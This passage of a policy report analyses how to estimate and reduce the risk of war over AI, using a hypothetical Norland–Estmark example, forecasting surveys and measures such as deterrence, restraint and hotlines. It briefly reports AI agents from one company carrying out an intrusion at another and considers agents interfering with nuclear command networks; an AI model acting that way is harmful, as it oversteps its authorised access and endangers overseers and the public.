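It is harder to estimate how likely deliberate war would be if inadvertent war were impossible. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they estimate a patient's risk of dying of cancer if there were no other cause of death. According to *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, the usual calculation gives that risk only if the causes of death are independent after accounting for the patient's known characteristics, and often they are not. The two pathways to war between Norland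 and Estmark probably would not meet this condition either. Without false alarms, the countries might have fewer frightening weeks and their leaders might trust each other a little more, which could also change the risk of deliberate war.

Lowering one hazard can also raise another. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) gives the example of a cancer treatment that lowers the hazard of dying from cancer but raises the hazard of dying from something else. A forecaster who changes one row of the table should therefore check whether the other rows need to change too.

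### How the question changes the answer

Many of the inputs will come from expert judgement, and experts give different answers depending on how finely a question divides the possibilities. The classic demonstration is a 1978 study of car mechanics, reprinted as *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012). One group of experienced mechanics saw a diagram with seven kinds of reason why a car might not start, the last being "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 failures each would explain. Another group saw the diagram with three of the branches missing. They should have moved all the failures from those branches to "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half that amount, and people who were not mechanics did much worse.

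Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations for why people underestimate the "other" category, and found that the main one was that people overlook causes that don't come to mind. Unclear categories made the problem worse. People forecasting war are likely to underestimate "other" in the same way. Someone who has just read about strikes on data centres, for example, may overlook the possibility of a war over an island.

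Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned this into a general account of how people judge probability. On their theory, people judge descriptions of events, so the same event can seem more likely when the description lists, or *unpacks*, the ways it could happen, and less likely when the description unpacks the alternatives. The probabilities people give separately to several mutually exclusive possibilities therefore tend to add up to more than the probability they give to at least one of them happening. When there are only two possibilities, the judgements usually add up to 100 per cent.

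Doctors show both patterns. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above", and "none of the above" averaged 50 per cent. The other half had a list with three more diagnoses, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 per cent. All the doctors were told that their answers had to add up to 100, but those with the short list still gave too much probability to the diagnoses it named.

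In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes, such as dying in hospital or living for more than ten years. The average estimates for the four outcomes should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 164. When medical students estimated the probability of just two outcomes for a similar patient, surviving his hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99 per cent.

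These experiments do not show that a longer list gives a better answer. People answering a single question can overlook important causes, as the mechanics' answers suggest. But in the heart-attack experiment every group gave a higher figure than the medical literature, so drawing attention to one outcome can push estimates of its probability too high. Long lists can also inflate the total if forecasters are reluctant to go below 1 per cent for any one cause. Ten separate causes of war would then add up to at least 10 per cent, even if the forecasters believed the total was lower.

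### Asking both ways

The best approach is to give each form of the question to a separate group and then investigate the difference between their answers. The groups should be separate because the first number people consider pulls their later answers towards it. *Anchoring effect*, a review of research on this tendency, cites a 1989 study by Scott Plous that found it in estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war.

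For the United States and China, the questions could read as follows.

1. **Single question:** What is the probability that a war between the United States and China begins between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036?
2. **Question by cause:** Imagine 1,000 ways those ten years could go. In how many does the first war between the two countries begin for each of these reasons, and in how many is there no war? The four numbers must add up to 1,000.
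   - Leaders order an attack to stop or keep a shift in power caused by AI, for example by bombing the other side's data centres.
   - An accident, a false alarm or a misread action leads to a war that would not otherwise have happened, for example after a warning system mistakes an exercise for an attack.
   - Leaders go to war over something else, for example because China invades Taiwan to bring it under Beijing's rule.
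3. **Strike question:** What is the probability that, in the same period and while the two countries are at peace, either one openly uses military force on the other's territory to slow its AI programme?
4. **Follow-up:** If that happens, what is the probability that the strike becomes a war within 90 days?

The second question asks for a number out of 1,000 because Tversky and Koehler report that the inflation is weaker when people judge frequencies. This format also makes it easier to give an answer below 1 per cent. Each cause has one example of about the same length because Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. A paragraph about data centres next to the bare words "any other cause" would bias answers towards data centres.

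The answers to the last two questions provide a check on the answer to the second. If a forecaster gives a strike an 8 per cent chance and the follow-up a 25 per cent chance, multiplying them gives 2 per cent, or 20 decades in 1,000. She should therefore give at least 20 for the first cause, because it also covers attacks aimed at the rival's armed forces.

Everyone also needs the same rules for deciding what happened:

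- A war is fighting between the two countries' armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months.
- It begins on the date of the first attack, even if the thousandth death comes after the forecast period has ended.
- Only the first war counts.
- Covert sabotage and cyberattacks do not count as a strike for the third question.
- Three judges, named in advance, assign the cause within two years of the first attack. They can divide a war between causes, with shares that add up to one.
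- If the judges do not have enough evidence to assign a cause, they cancel the second question but not the first.

The rules on causes are the weakest part. Historians still disagree about what caused the war in 1914, and a government that used an accident as a pretext would have good reason to hide it. Two years might be enough to obtain official statements but not cabinet papers. Keeping the single question separate at least lets forecasters score the total without waiting for the archives.

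Suppose the group with the single question gives a median of 4 per cent, while the other group estimates that the three causes would lead to war in 30, 30 and 40 out of 1,000 decades, or 10 per cent in all. The organiser should first ask the single-question group which causes they had in mind. If most of them never thought of a false alarm, their figure is too low and they should raise it. The other group should then defend each of its numbers with a base rate or a chain of steps, and reduce any that rest only on a vivid example.

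Both groups then see all the answers and the reasons for them, and each forecaster gives a final total and a breakdown that adds up to it. If the groups end up at, say, 5 and 8 per cent, the organiser should publish both figures with their breakdowns, because the gap roughly measures how much the estimate still depends on the wording.

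## What a merged estimate gets wrong

In the ten-year example, Norland and Estmark have a 7.1 per cent chance of going to war. A forecaster who publishes only that figure has done her arithmetic correctly, but she has left out how much of the risk comes from each pathway. Readers need that breakdown to estimate when war is most likely, judge whether AI has changed the risk, take account of a new study, or compare the risk with history.

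### Timing

In the example, the hazard is 0.55 per cent a year for the first eight years and 1.5 per cent a year for the last two, when one state seems close to a decisive lead in AI. These hazards add up to 7.4 percentage points over ten years. Someone who knows only the total will probably spread it evenly, at 0.74 per cent a year, and miss the increase in the last two years.

The flat rate gives a 3.6 per cent chance of war over the first five years, when the correct figure is 2.7. For the last two years, if peace has held until then, it gives 1.5 per cent, half the correct figure of 3.0.

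Updating on quiet years can make the error worse. Suppose the forecaster gives her 0.74 per cent estimate the weight of a hundred years of observation. After eight quiet years she lowers it to 0.74/108, or 0.69 per cent, just before the real hazard almost triples. The quiet years were evidence about false alarms and border disputes, but very weak evidence about what a cabinet would do once a rival was close to AGI, because no rival had been close.

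A flat rate is correct when the forecaster expects two dangerous years but has no idea which they will be. Each year then has a one in five chance of being dangerous, and the average hazard is 0.74 per cent in every year. If she learns something about the timing, for example that Estmark's models have begun to design their successors, she should raise the deliberate hazard for the next year or two and leave the other hazards unchanged, unless the news affects them too. With only a merged rate, she has to guess how far to move the whole figure.

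### Effects that cancel out

Suppose both countries install AI that resolves false alarms faster, which halves the inadvertent hazard and takes one point off the ten-year total. The same advances in AI make each government more afraid of the other's programme, which adds one point of deliberate risk in the last two years. The total is still 7.4 points, so anyone comparing the merged estimates from before and after would conclude that AI had made no difference.

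But the inadvertent risk has halved, and the deliberate risk has risen by about 40 per cent. More of the risk also comes later, because the total hazard falls to 0.45 per cent a year in the first eight years and rises to 1.9 per cent a year in the last two.

AI could plausibly have opposite effects like these. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might prevent some wars caused by misperception and help states monitor arms control agreements, but could also make states afraid of being overtaken. Baum and colleagues describe an older example. Many people believe that keeping nuclear forces on high alert deters an attack, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely. The best level of alert therefore depends on how likely each kind of war is, and the sum of the two probabilities doesn't help in choosing it.

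Forecasters can also disagree about the two pathways and still publish the same merged estimate. If one puts 3.4 points on the deliberate pathway and 1 on the inadvertent, and another does the reverse, both will report a total of 4.4. They may never discover the disagreement if they compare only totals.

### Evidence applied to the wrong risk

Suppose a sound study finds that AI advice makes officers twice as likely to believe a false alarm, and that this doubles the inadvertent hazard. In the example, inadvertent risk rises from 2 points to 4, the total rises from 7.4 to 9.4, and the probability of war rises from 7.1 to about 9.0 per cent. A forecaster who has only the merged hazard might double all of it, which would raise the total to 14.8 points and the probability of war to about 13.8 per cent. Her estimate would rise by about 6.7 percentage points, although the study supports a rise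 of only about 1.9.

The correct adjustment depends on the pathway's share of the total. If a pathway makes up a share *w* of the total hazard *H*, and new evidence multiplies that pathway by *k*, then

new H = H × (1 + w(k − 1))

The inadvertent share in the example is 27 per cent, so doubling the inadvertent risk multiplies the total by 1.27. If the share were 10 per cent, the same study would raise the estimated probability of war to only 7.8 per cent, and if it were 60 per cent, to 11.2 per cent. Someone who does not know *w* cannot use the study properly, however good it is.

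Reassuring evidence causes the same problem. If new research showed that preventive attacks were half as likely as the forecaster had thought, the probability of war should fall from 7.1 to 6.0 per cent. Halving the merged hazard would instead lower it to 3.6 per cent. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI is a good reason to lower the deliberate hazard, but it has much less bearing on the risk that a radar failure leads to war.

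### Base rates from the wrong history

A near miss shows how officials handle a warning they have reason to doubt, but very little about whether a cabinet would bomb a data centre after three weeks of discussion. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria show that governments attack programmes they fear, at least when the target has no nuclear weapons. But the raids are not evidence about false alarms, because nobody mistook an exercise for an attack.

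Pooling the two records gives a rate that is too low for strikes and too high for near misses. Two of the four strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran led to sustained fighting, and none of the 13 near misses on the Chatham House list did. The pooled rate is therefore 2 wars in 17 incidents, or 12 per cent, about a quarter of the rate for strikes alone. Applied to near misses, which occurred about once every four years, it implies a war risk of about 3 per cent a year, nearly fifteen times the inadvertent hazard in the example.

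The only nuclear war on record is no better as a general base rate. Baum and colleagues (2018) calculate a rate of about 1.4 per cent a year from one nuclear war in 72 years, but reject that figure for several reasons. One is that only the United States had nuclear weapons at the end of the Second World War, so it could use them without fear of nuclear retaliation. It also used them deliberately. Even if the rate were sound, it would apply to deliberate attacks on states that cannot retaliate in kind, so a forecaster could not use it for mistaken launches.

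### What published work counts

Most published work on these risks was not meant to separate deliberate preventive war from inadvertent escalation, so forecasters who use it have to check what each figure includes.

The 2018 model by Baum and colleagues comes closest to a usable breakdown. It covers any nuclear attack by one state on another and lists 14 ways such a war could begin. Six are knowing first strikes, three after intentional escalation and three after inadvertent escalation. The other eight begin with a false belief about a nuclear attack, which a technical glitch or a bomb stolen by terrorists might cause.

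A forecaster could use this list to cover most of the inadvertent pathway by adding the three kinds of inadvertent escalation to the eight kinds of false belief. The three kinds of intentional escalation are harder to use because a nuclear strike in a war over Kashmir and one meant to stop a rival's AI programme would both fall under the same heading. She would have to separate them by motive.

The model contains no probabilities because Baum and colleagues thought that any figures would involve a lot of guesswork and probably be badly wrong. Instead, they provide 60 historical incidents, of which 29 involve intentional escalation, 5 involve inadvertent escalation, and 26 could have led to a false belief about an attack.

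Those counts do not measure each category's share of the risk, partly because the search for incidents was more thorough for some categories than for others. One of the 26 is the purchase of an Australian ranch by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to mine uranium there for a bomb. Few people would give it the same weight as Petrov's false alarm in 1983. Experts also disagree about how close the serious incidents came to war. The Chatham House report argues that many came quite close, whereas the researcher Tertrais argues that none has come close since 1945.

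Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The main question was how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The experts' median answer was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. Spread evenly over twenty years, these are hazards of about 0.26 and 0.05 per cent a year.

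Neither figure is a forecast of war over AI, or of war between any particular pair of states. The main question does not divide the risk by cause. The experts did divide it by region, and typically assigned 10 to 15 per cent of it to war between the United States and China, which implies a less than 1 per cent chance of such a war by 2045.

Other questions in the survey separate deliberate, inadvertent and accidental nuclear detonations, but only up to 2030. They exclude tests and count only mistaken retaliation as inadvertent. Participants estimated the probability of each type of detonation and how much it would change their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045.

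| Detonation by 2030 | Probability, experts | Probability, superforecasters | Change in catastrophe forecast, experts | Change in catastrophe forecast, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 0.5% | × 4 | × 6.7 |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% | × 3 | × 3 |
| Accidental | 1.0% | 0.05% | × 1 | × 1 |

The two groups disagree about the likely cause of a detonation as well as the size of the risk. Adding up the experts' medians makes some kind of error more than twice as likely as a deliberate detonation, while for the superforecasters a deliberate detonation is more than three times as likely as an error. The 5 and 1 per cent figures show that the experts were more worried, but don't show this disagreement about cause.

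These answers are still not enough to split the 5 per cent. In principle, multiplying the probability of a detonation by its effect on the forecast gives the share of catastrophes that would follow or include such a detonation before 2030. The experts' shares are 4 per cent for deliberate detonations, 3.9 for inadvertent ones and 1 for accidental ones, or about 9 per cent in all. But about a quarter of the forecast period falls before 2030, and a catastrophe in those years would require a detonation, so the total should be at least 25 per cent if the risk is steady. The answers are clearly inconsistent, which can happen when medians come from separate questions.

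The experts' multiplier of 1 for accidents also reflects effects that cancel out. About half of the experts would raise their forecast after an accidental detonation. Roughly 15 per cent of participants would lower it because they think the shock might push governments to reduce the danger.

The survey also gives a rough lower bound on the share of the risk that comes from inadvertent and accidental use. The median expert thought that "failsafe reviews", in which every nuclear-armed state looks for ways its weapons could go off by mistake, would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent. If the reviews reduced only the risk from mistakes, mistakes would have to account for at least a fifth of the total. The superforecasters' median of 10 per cent implies at least a tenth. Both bounds are too high if reviews would also reduce deliberate use, perhaps by improving relations between the states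 that carried them out.

For the United States and China alone, Williams and colleagues asked about a conflict that causes 500 deaths by 2030. The median estimate was 10 per cent among experts and 6 per cent among superforecasters, or very roughly 2 and 1.2 per cent a year. This is the survey's closest estimate of the risk of war between the two leading AI powers, but it includes fighting that starts for any reason. The experts also gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25 per cent chance, and that risk may account for much of their 10 per cent. If so, most of the 10 per cent belongs to the third class, wars over something else. Treating the whole figure as the risk of a war over AI could overstate that risk several times over, and we can't tell from the survey by how much.

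Kempkey and colleagues describe a chain from smaller wars to a great-power war, but do not estimate the probability of a great-power war. The chain has a single term for escalation, which covers inadvertent contact between the great powers' forces, commitments that leaders feel unable to abandon, and allies that drag their patrons into a fight. A war that grew out of inadvertent contact would normally belong to the inadvertent pathway, while one fought to rescue an ally would usually be a war over something else.

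The evidence cited for serious escalation pressure during the Cold War is just as varied. It includes 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984, and a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally. In 41 per cent of those cases, the promise failed to stop the other side from escalating. The false alarms are evidence about mistakes, while the deterrence failures are mostly evidence about choices, so a forecaster would have to split the escalation term in two before using either to estimate it.

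A second model in the same paper multiplies the normal rate of great-power crises by an "instability effect", where a value of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference. The value could also be 1 if smaller wars made leaders more cautious about accidents but more afraid of a shift in power, and the two effects cancelled out. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. The spread of AI drives several of their pathways at once, so adding the pathways together could count it more than once, while treating them as separate misses the ways they reinforce each other. They identify the shared causes but do not try to estimate the net effect.

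Rendall and colleagues list "triggering a war" as one of three dangers of an AI race, along with being overtaken by a rival and losing control of the AI. They clearly separate the argument about automation and shorter decision times from the argument about preventive war, but give no probability for either. If someone else assigned, say, 10 per cent to "triggering a war", that number would cover both arguments and have all the defects of a merged estimate.

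| Work | What it counts | Figure | Can a reader separate the pathways? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | Any nuclear attack by one state on another | None | Mostly, but intentional strikes need dividing by motive |
| Williams and colleagues, main question | More than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | 5% (experts), 1% (superforecasters) | No, apart from a rough lower bound for mistakes |
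| Williams and colleagues, detonations | Three kinds of nuclear detonation by 2030 | 0.05% to 1.3% | Partly, but a detonation need not start a war |
| Williams and colleagues, US-China conflict | 500 deaths by 2030, for any reason | 10% (experts), 6% (superforecasters) | No |
| Kempkey and colleagues | Great-power war that smaller wars make more likely | None | No, because one term covers several causes |
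| Rendall and colleagues | War that an AI race makes more likely | None | Yes in the argument, but there is no number to divide |

### When a single figure is enough

The best reason to merge the two estimates is that there is little data. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports on three workshops in which 36 experts estimated how a crisis between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China might escalate. Every crisis began with 25 deaths, caused by deliberate violence in some scenarios and unintended violence in others. The organisers had hoped to find out which kinds of crisis were more dangerous, but the experts' estimates varied so widely that no comparison came close to statistical significance. In one of the China scenarios, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

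If experts cannot agree on a total to within a factor of a billion, dividing it into parts may seem pointless. The workshops also give a reason to distrust detailed breakdowns. There were sixteen possible sequences of steps from the first deaths to a nuclear strike on an American state. On average, a participant's estimates implied a 70 to 75 per cent chance that an all-out war, if it happened, would follow that participant's favourite sequence. Yet participants had between five and eight different favourites for each scenario. Many must have been much too sure of how a war would unfold, even though most had stressed the uncertainty in discussion.

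Splitting a sparse record into categories can also raise the total estimate. Given 77 years without a major war between nuclear powers, Laplace's rule yields a rate of 1.3 per cent a year. A forecaster who applies the rule separately to deliberate wars, inadvertent wars and wars over something else gets 1.3 per cent for each and 3.8 per cent in total. Her estimate triples without any new evidence because the rule adds one imaginary war for each category. She can avoid this by estimating the total first and then dividing it, which amounts to giving each category a third of an imaginary war.

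That is an argument for starting with the total, but she can still break it down afterwards. People can also agree about the parts of a risk while disagreeing about its size. Participants in the Carnegie Endowment workshops ranked the importance of the steps in an escalation fairly similarly, though partly because of how the organisers defined the measure. When forecasters disagree about the mix, a merged figure hides that disagreement. For the superforecasters and experts in the survey by Williams and colleagues, arguing about why one group feared mistakes and the other did not would have been more useful than arguing about the difference between 1 and 5 per cent.

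Another reason to merge the estimates is that the boundary between the categories is unclear. Baum and colleagues concede that their two main types of nuclear war are not completely distinct, and place an unauthorised nuclear launch in a "grey area" between them. Rendall and colleagues describe a case that is hard to classify under this report's coding rules too. Because AI is hard to count and assess, two governments could go to war, each believing it would probably win. The war is inadvertent if one of them would have held back had it known that hackers had already compromised its forces. If both simply overrated their own AI, it is hard to say whether they were wrong about current events or wrongly forecast how the war would go.

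Blurred cases make the shares less certain, but the shares are still useful. If coders agree on how to classify three quarters of the risk and cannot place the rest, the forecaster can still publish a minimum and a maximum share for each pathway. If the deliberate share runs from 20 to 45 per cent, a reader at least knows that a study of false alarms should not change the whole estimate.

Finally, some users only need a total. A government deciding how much attention to give war, compared with pandemics or terrorism, can mostly do without a breakdown. So can a company deciding whether to keep a factory in a country that any war would cut off. But even these users need an estimate for the right period. A company signing a two-year lease in the ninth year of the example needs the 3.0 per cent for those two years, and a flat rate would mislead it.

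Officials who have to respond to a danger usually need more than a single probability. The Carnegie Endowment recounts Bob Woodward's report that an American intelligence assessment in autumn 2022 gave a 50 per cent chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The assessment specified a trigger and a decision-maker, and fear of that outcome apparently led Washington to warn Moscow of the consequences. A warning made sense because using the weapons would have been a deliberate choice. An estimate of the risk of nuclear use that winter, without the trigger or the decision-maker, would have been just as alarming but much less helpful.

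A merged estimate is therefore good enough if its users need only the total for the stated period and do not plan to update it with evidence about one pathway. It also works if every likely change would raise or lower all the hazards in the same proportion, as a general worsening of relations might. Changes in AI are unlikely to meet that condition for long, because progress towards AGI and the use of narrow AI in warning centres can change at different rates and in different directions. Someone who has already estimated the pathways separately loses nothing by publishing the breakdown with the total.

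### A checklist for judging an estimate

1. Which states does the estimate cover, between which dates, and what counts as a war? A figure for nuclear detonations, strikes or any fighting with 500 deaths needs converting first.
2. How much of the total comes from deliberate war, inadvertent war and war over something else? If the forecaster cannot give exact shares, does she give a range?
3. Do the parts add up to the total, and does each mixed case appear only once?
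4. Does the hazard change from year to year? If it is flat, is that because the timing is unknown or because nobody thought about it?
5. Does the base rate for each pathway come from cases of the same kind?
6. When new evidence changed the estimate, did the forecaster apply it only to the risks it concerns?
7. If the estimate shows that AI makes no difference, could a fall in one pathway be hiding a rise in the other?
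8. How far apart were the individual forecasters, and did they disagree about the size of the risk, its causes or both?

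## Choosing measures for each pathway

A government may be tempted to launch a preventive attack if it would stop much of a feared shift in power at little risk of a full war. The target can reduce the temptation by making the strike less effective or more dangerous for the attacker, or by making the shift less threatening. These measures do little to fix a faulty warning system. Preventing an inadvertent war requires reducing false signals, helping officers recognise them, and giving leaders time to talk.

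### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on an AI programme into "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward".

Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed. A state can intercept missiles, hide or harden its facilities, or spread its computing so widely that no single loss matters. But it pays most of the cost in advance and may slow its own research, and the attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller notes that poor odds deter an attacker only if trying is expensive. A missile strike is expensive, but a government could afford repeated cyberattacks even if each had only a tiny chance of working.

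Iran had spread its nuclear programme over several sites, some deep underground, but this did not prevent Israel and the United States from bombing it in June 2025. Dispersal may have shortened the delay that the bombing caused to the programme.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) bases a whole strategy on resilience. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as they evolve, rather than try to win or slow the race to AGI. The goal is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. Mazarr proposes something similar in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he argues that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, and that resilience could have the same effect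 for AI.

Resilience is useful even if nobody can predict what AGI will do. But it makes a strike on data centres less effective without making the rival government less afraid. If that government still expected to lose everything, it might attack the state itself instead of its data centres.

Threats of retaliation may cost less than protection, particularly for the United States, which already pays for forces designed to fight China. The main difficulty is making them credible. Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals do much to discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure, but neither side knows exactly how small an attack must be to escape a nuclear response. Announcing a red line makes a threat more believable, but an opponent can then safely do anything just short of it. American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats over the past decade.

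The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attacks on nuclear programmes, but none of the targets in their data had nuclear weapons. Mueller points out that hostility between states is common and war between them is rare, especially over the past 80 years. But few of those hostile states expected to lose their position permanently if they waited.

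Reassurance makes peace more attractive relative to war. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AGI race could feel as desperate as Japan's did in 1941. To reassure them, the United States could share technology, open its programmes to scrutiny, or even leave its data centres vulnerable so that China could punish it for misusing AGI. He warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments trust actions more than words. Rewards work best if they continue only while the other side behaves well. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war, although companies trying to attract investment have more influence over such claims than Washington does.

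### Making restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. The paper identifies two main problems.

The *power shift problem* is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial once it has powerful AI. A trillion-dollar fine would matter much less to an economy that AI had made ten times larger. The *type shift problem* is that intentions change. An election can bring in more aggressive leaders, and restrained leaders may become aggressive once they can achieve dominance.

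States often signal good intentions by accepting a loss that an aggressive state would refuse. Patell and Guest argue that spending money in advance cannot send that signal here, because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack. Suppose that avoiding one is worth 0.3 to a restrained Estmark and 0.8 to an aggressive Estmark that plans to dominate Norland later. Either would spend up to 0.3, but only the aggressive Estmark would spend more, so spending above 0.3 would be a sign of aggression.

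A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise is better in principle. Leaders who make a public pledge risk their reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it. A stronger version would use *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise to a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to confront the host and the rival at once. Nobody knows how large the deposit would need to be, and Patell and Guest accept that the idea is far outside current policy.

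Other measures would try to make aggression impossible, such as AI systems that refuse to help attack another country or weapons that fire only in response to an attack. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. A rival would also need proof that no secret models existed, and a model that refused to help with an attack might still help build a successor without that restriction.

In the near term, the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents that define how a developer wants its AI to behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. Regular diplomacy would help with the type shift problem by giving rivals fresh evidence of American intentions. Patell and Guest think each measure would probably be inadequate alone, but several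 together might be enough.

They concede that restraint would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American aggression. Most rivals will be less certain, and a small change in their beliefs can affect whether they attack. In the basic case of the two-period model, Norland attacks if *q* is above 0.8. Suppose its ministers are 90 per cent sure that a shift in power is coming and 95 per cent sure that Estmark would exploit it. Then *q* is about 0.86 and they attack. If Estmark's promises lower the second figure to 85 per cent, *q* falls to about 0.77 and they wait.

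The promises have to reassure Norland much more if it expects the shift to last. If the second period counts five times as much as the first, and war costs rise in proportion, Norland attacks whenever *q* is above 0.24. Its ministers would then wait only if they put the chance of exploitation below about 27 per cent. Restraint is therefore most promising when the rival expects to catch up.

### Human control of nuclear launch

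In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that China's account of Xi's September 2026 meeting with Donald Trump similarly affirms that "AI must be kept under human control". The new wording is broader but less specific. Neither government appears to have withdrawn the 2024 pledge, but it is a political statement, and neither side can easily inspect the other's command software.

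The pledge covers only the final decision to launch, not the warnings and advice that inform it. Since neither country was likely to let a machine order a launch anyway, the pledge probably removes only a small part of the risk of inadvertent escalation between them.

A wider agreement could matter more for weaker nuclear powers. Horowitz suggests that states agree to keep a person in the loop for nuclear launches, which would restrict automatic "dead hand" systems. He expects the states least sure that their forces would survive a first strike to be the least willing to sign. Helping these states feel secure might therefore do more than pressing them to sign.

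### Hotlines and the 2026 agreements

At the September 2026 summit, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls these "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI in general (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments planned a dialogue on AI for November. China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

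The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants the US and China each to be able to alert the other quickly when something goes badly wrong with one of its own models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the talks were still to come on 17 November, and public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

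Lonergan describes these steps as *confidence-building measures*, voluntary arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other. They are meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. They offer little to a government that fears a rival's AGI, because they do not limit AI development or change the balance of AI power.

American and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). After Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion, five days passed before the public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible. For a hotline to help if a company's agents interfered with a nuclear command network, the company would have to recognise them as its own and tell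 its government within minutes.

Suppose a call reduced the average time to resolve an alarm from 3.5 minutes to 2.5. With eight minutes to decide, the share of alarms still unresolved would fall from about 10 to 4 per cent. But the call helps only if the listener believes the caller, and a state that had attacked deliberately might also call it an accident. A denial is more convincing if the other side can check it, for instance when it comes with flight data or an order for nearby forces to pull back.

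The evidence for hotlines is mostly indirect. In one set of games, language models fought less when they could communicate. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the containment of Cold War proxy wars partly to reliable communication. But in 1950 Washington dismissed China's warnings about Korea, so a hotline might not have helped.

### Testing and an agreement on incidents

Testing can remove faults from a warning program before officers depend on it, but rare errors take many trials to find. By the 3/*n* rule, a program would have to pass about 3,000 independent tests without a false alarm before its developers could be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below one in a thousand. The tests would also have to resemble real conditions. Horowitz warns that algorithms can fail unpredictably in situations their training data did not cover. A program could therefore pass every simulated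 test and still misread an unusual military exercise.

Armed forces should test officers and software together, not just the software, and include cases where the software is wrong. Horowitz describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

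Horowitz also recommends teaching operators about the limits of algorithms. The training would need to be thorough, because in his experiment with Kahn, people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much. A short introductory course might therefore make officers less careful.

For incidents between forces, Horowitz proposes an *autonomous incidents agreement* modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The naval agreement used notification and information sharing to prevent misunderstandings about ships and their movements. The new one would encourage states to share information about autonomous systems, especially those in the field. It could be valuable because a government will find it hard to convince a rival that a software fault was an accident.

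Horowitz thinks that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly", and that an agreement on autonomous systems would work best in peacetime. That is a serious limitation if most of the risk comes in crises. In the version of the escalation chain that separates calm periods from crises, crises accounted for 87 per cent of the risk. An agreement that cut the risk by 30 per cent in calm periods but had no effect in crises would reduce the total by only about 4 per cent. The reduction would be larger if officers kept using the same procedures during a crisis.

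An agreement would also be harder to apply to drones than to ships, because nobody can see from outside how much of a drone's behaviour is autonomous. States may fear that sharing information will reveal their capabilities or help a rival make its own weapons more reliable. Horowitz suggests starting with technology that improves safety without improving performance, like the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but he admits that the AI equivalent is unclear.

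### Measures that work against each other

Most of these measures are untried for AI, so the effects in the table are judgements about direction and say nothing about size.

| Measure | Deliberate pathway | Inadvertent pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Spare computing and faster repair | Down | Little effect |
| Moving data centres underground | Down once finished, possibly up during construction | Little effect |
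| Threats of retaliation | Down if the rival believes them, up if they increase its fear | Up if forces go on higher alert |
| Automated retaliation | Down | Up sharply |
| Threats to sabotage AI projects | Unclear | Up |
| Credible promises of restraint | Down | Slightly down |
| Openness about AI programmes | Down or up, depending on what it reveals | Down |
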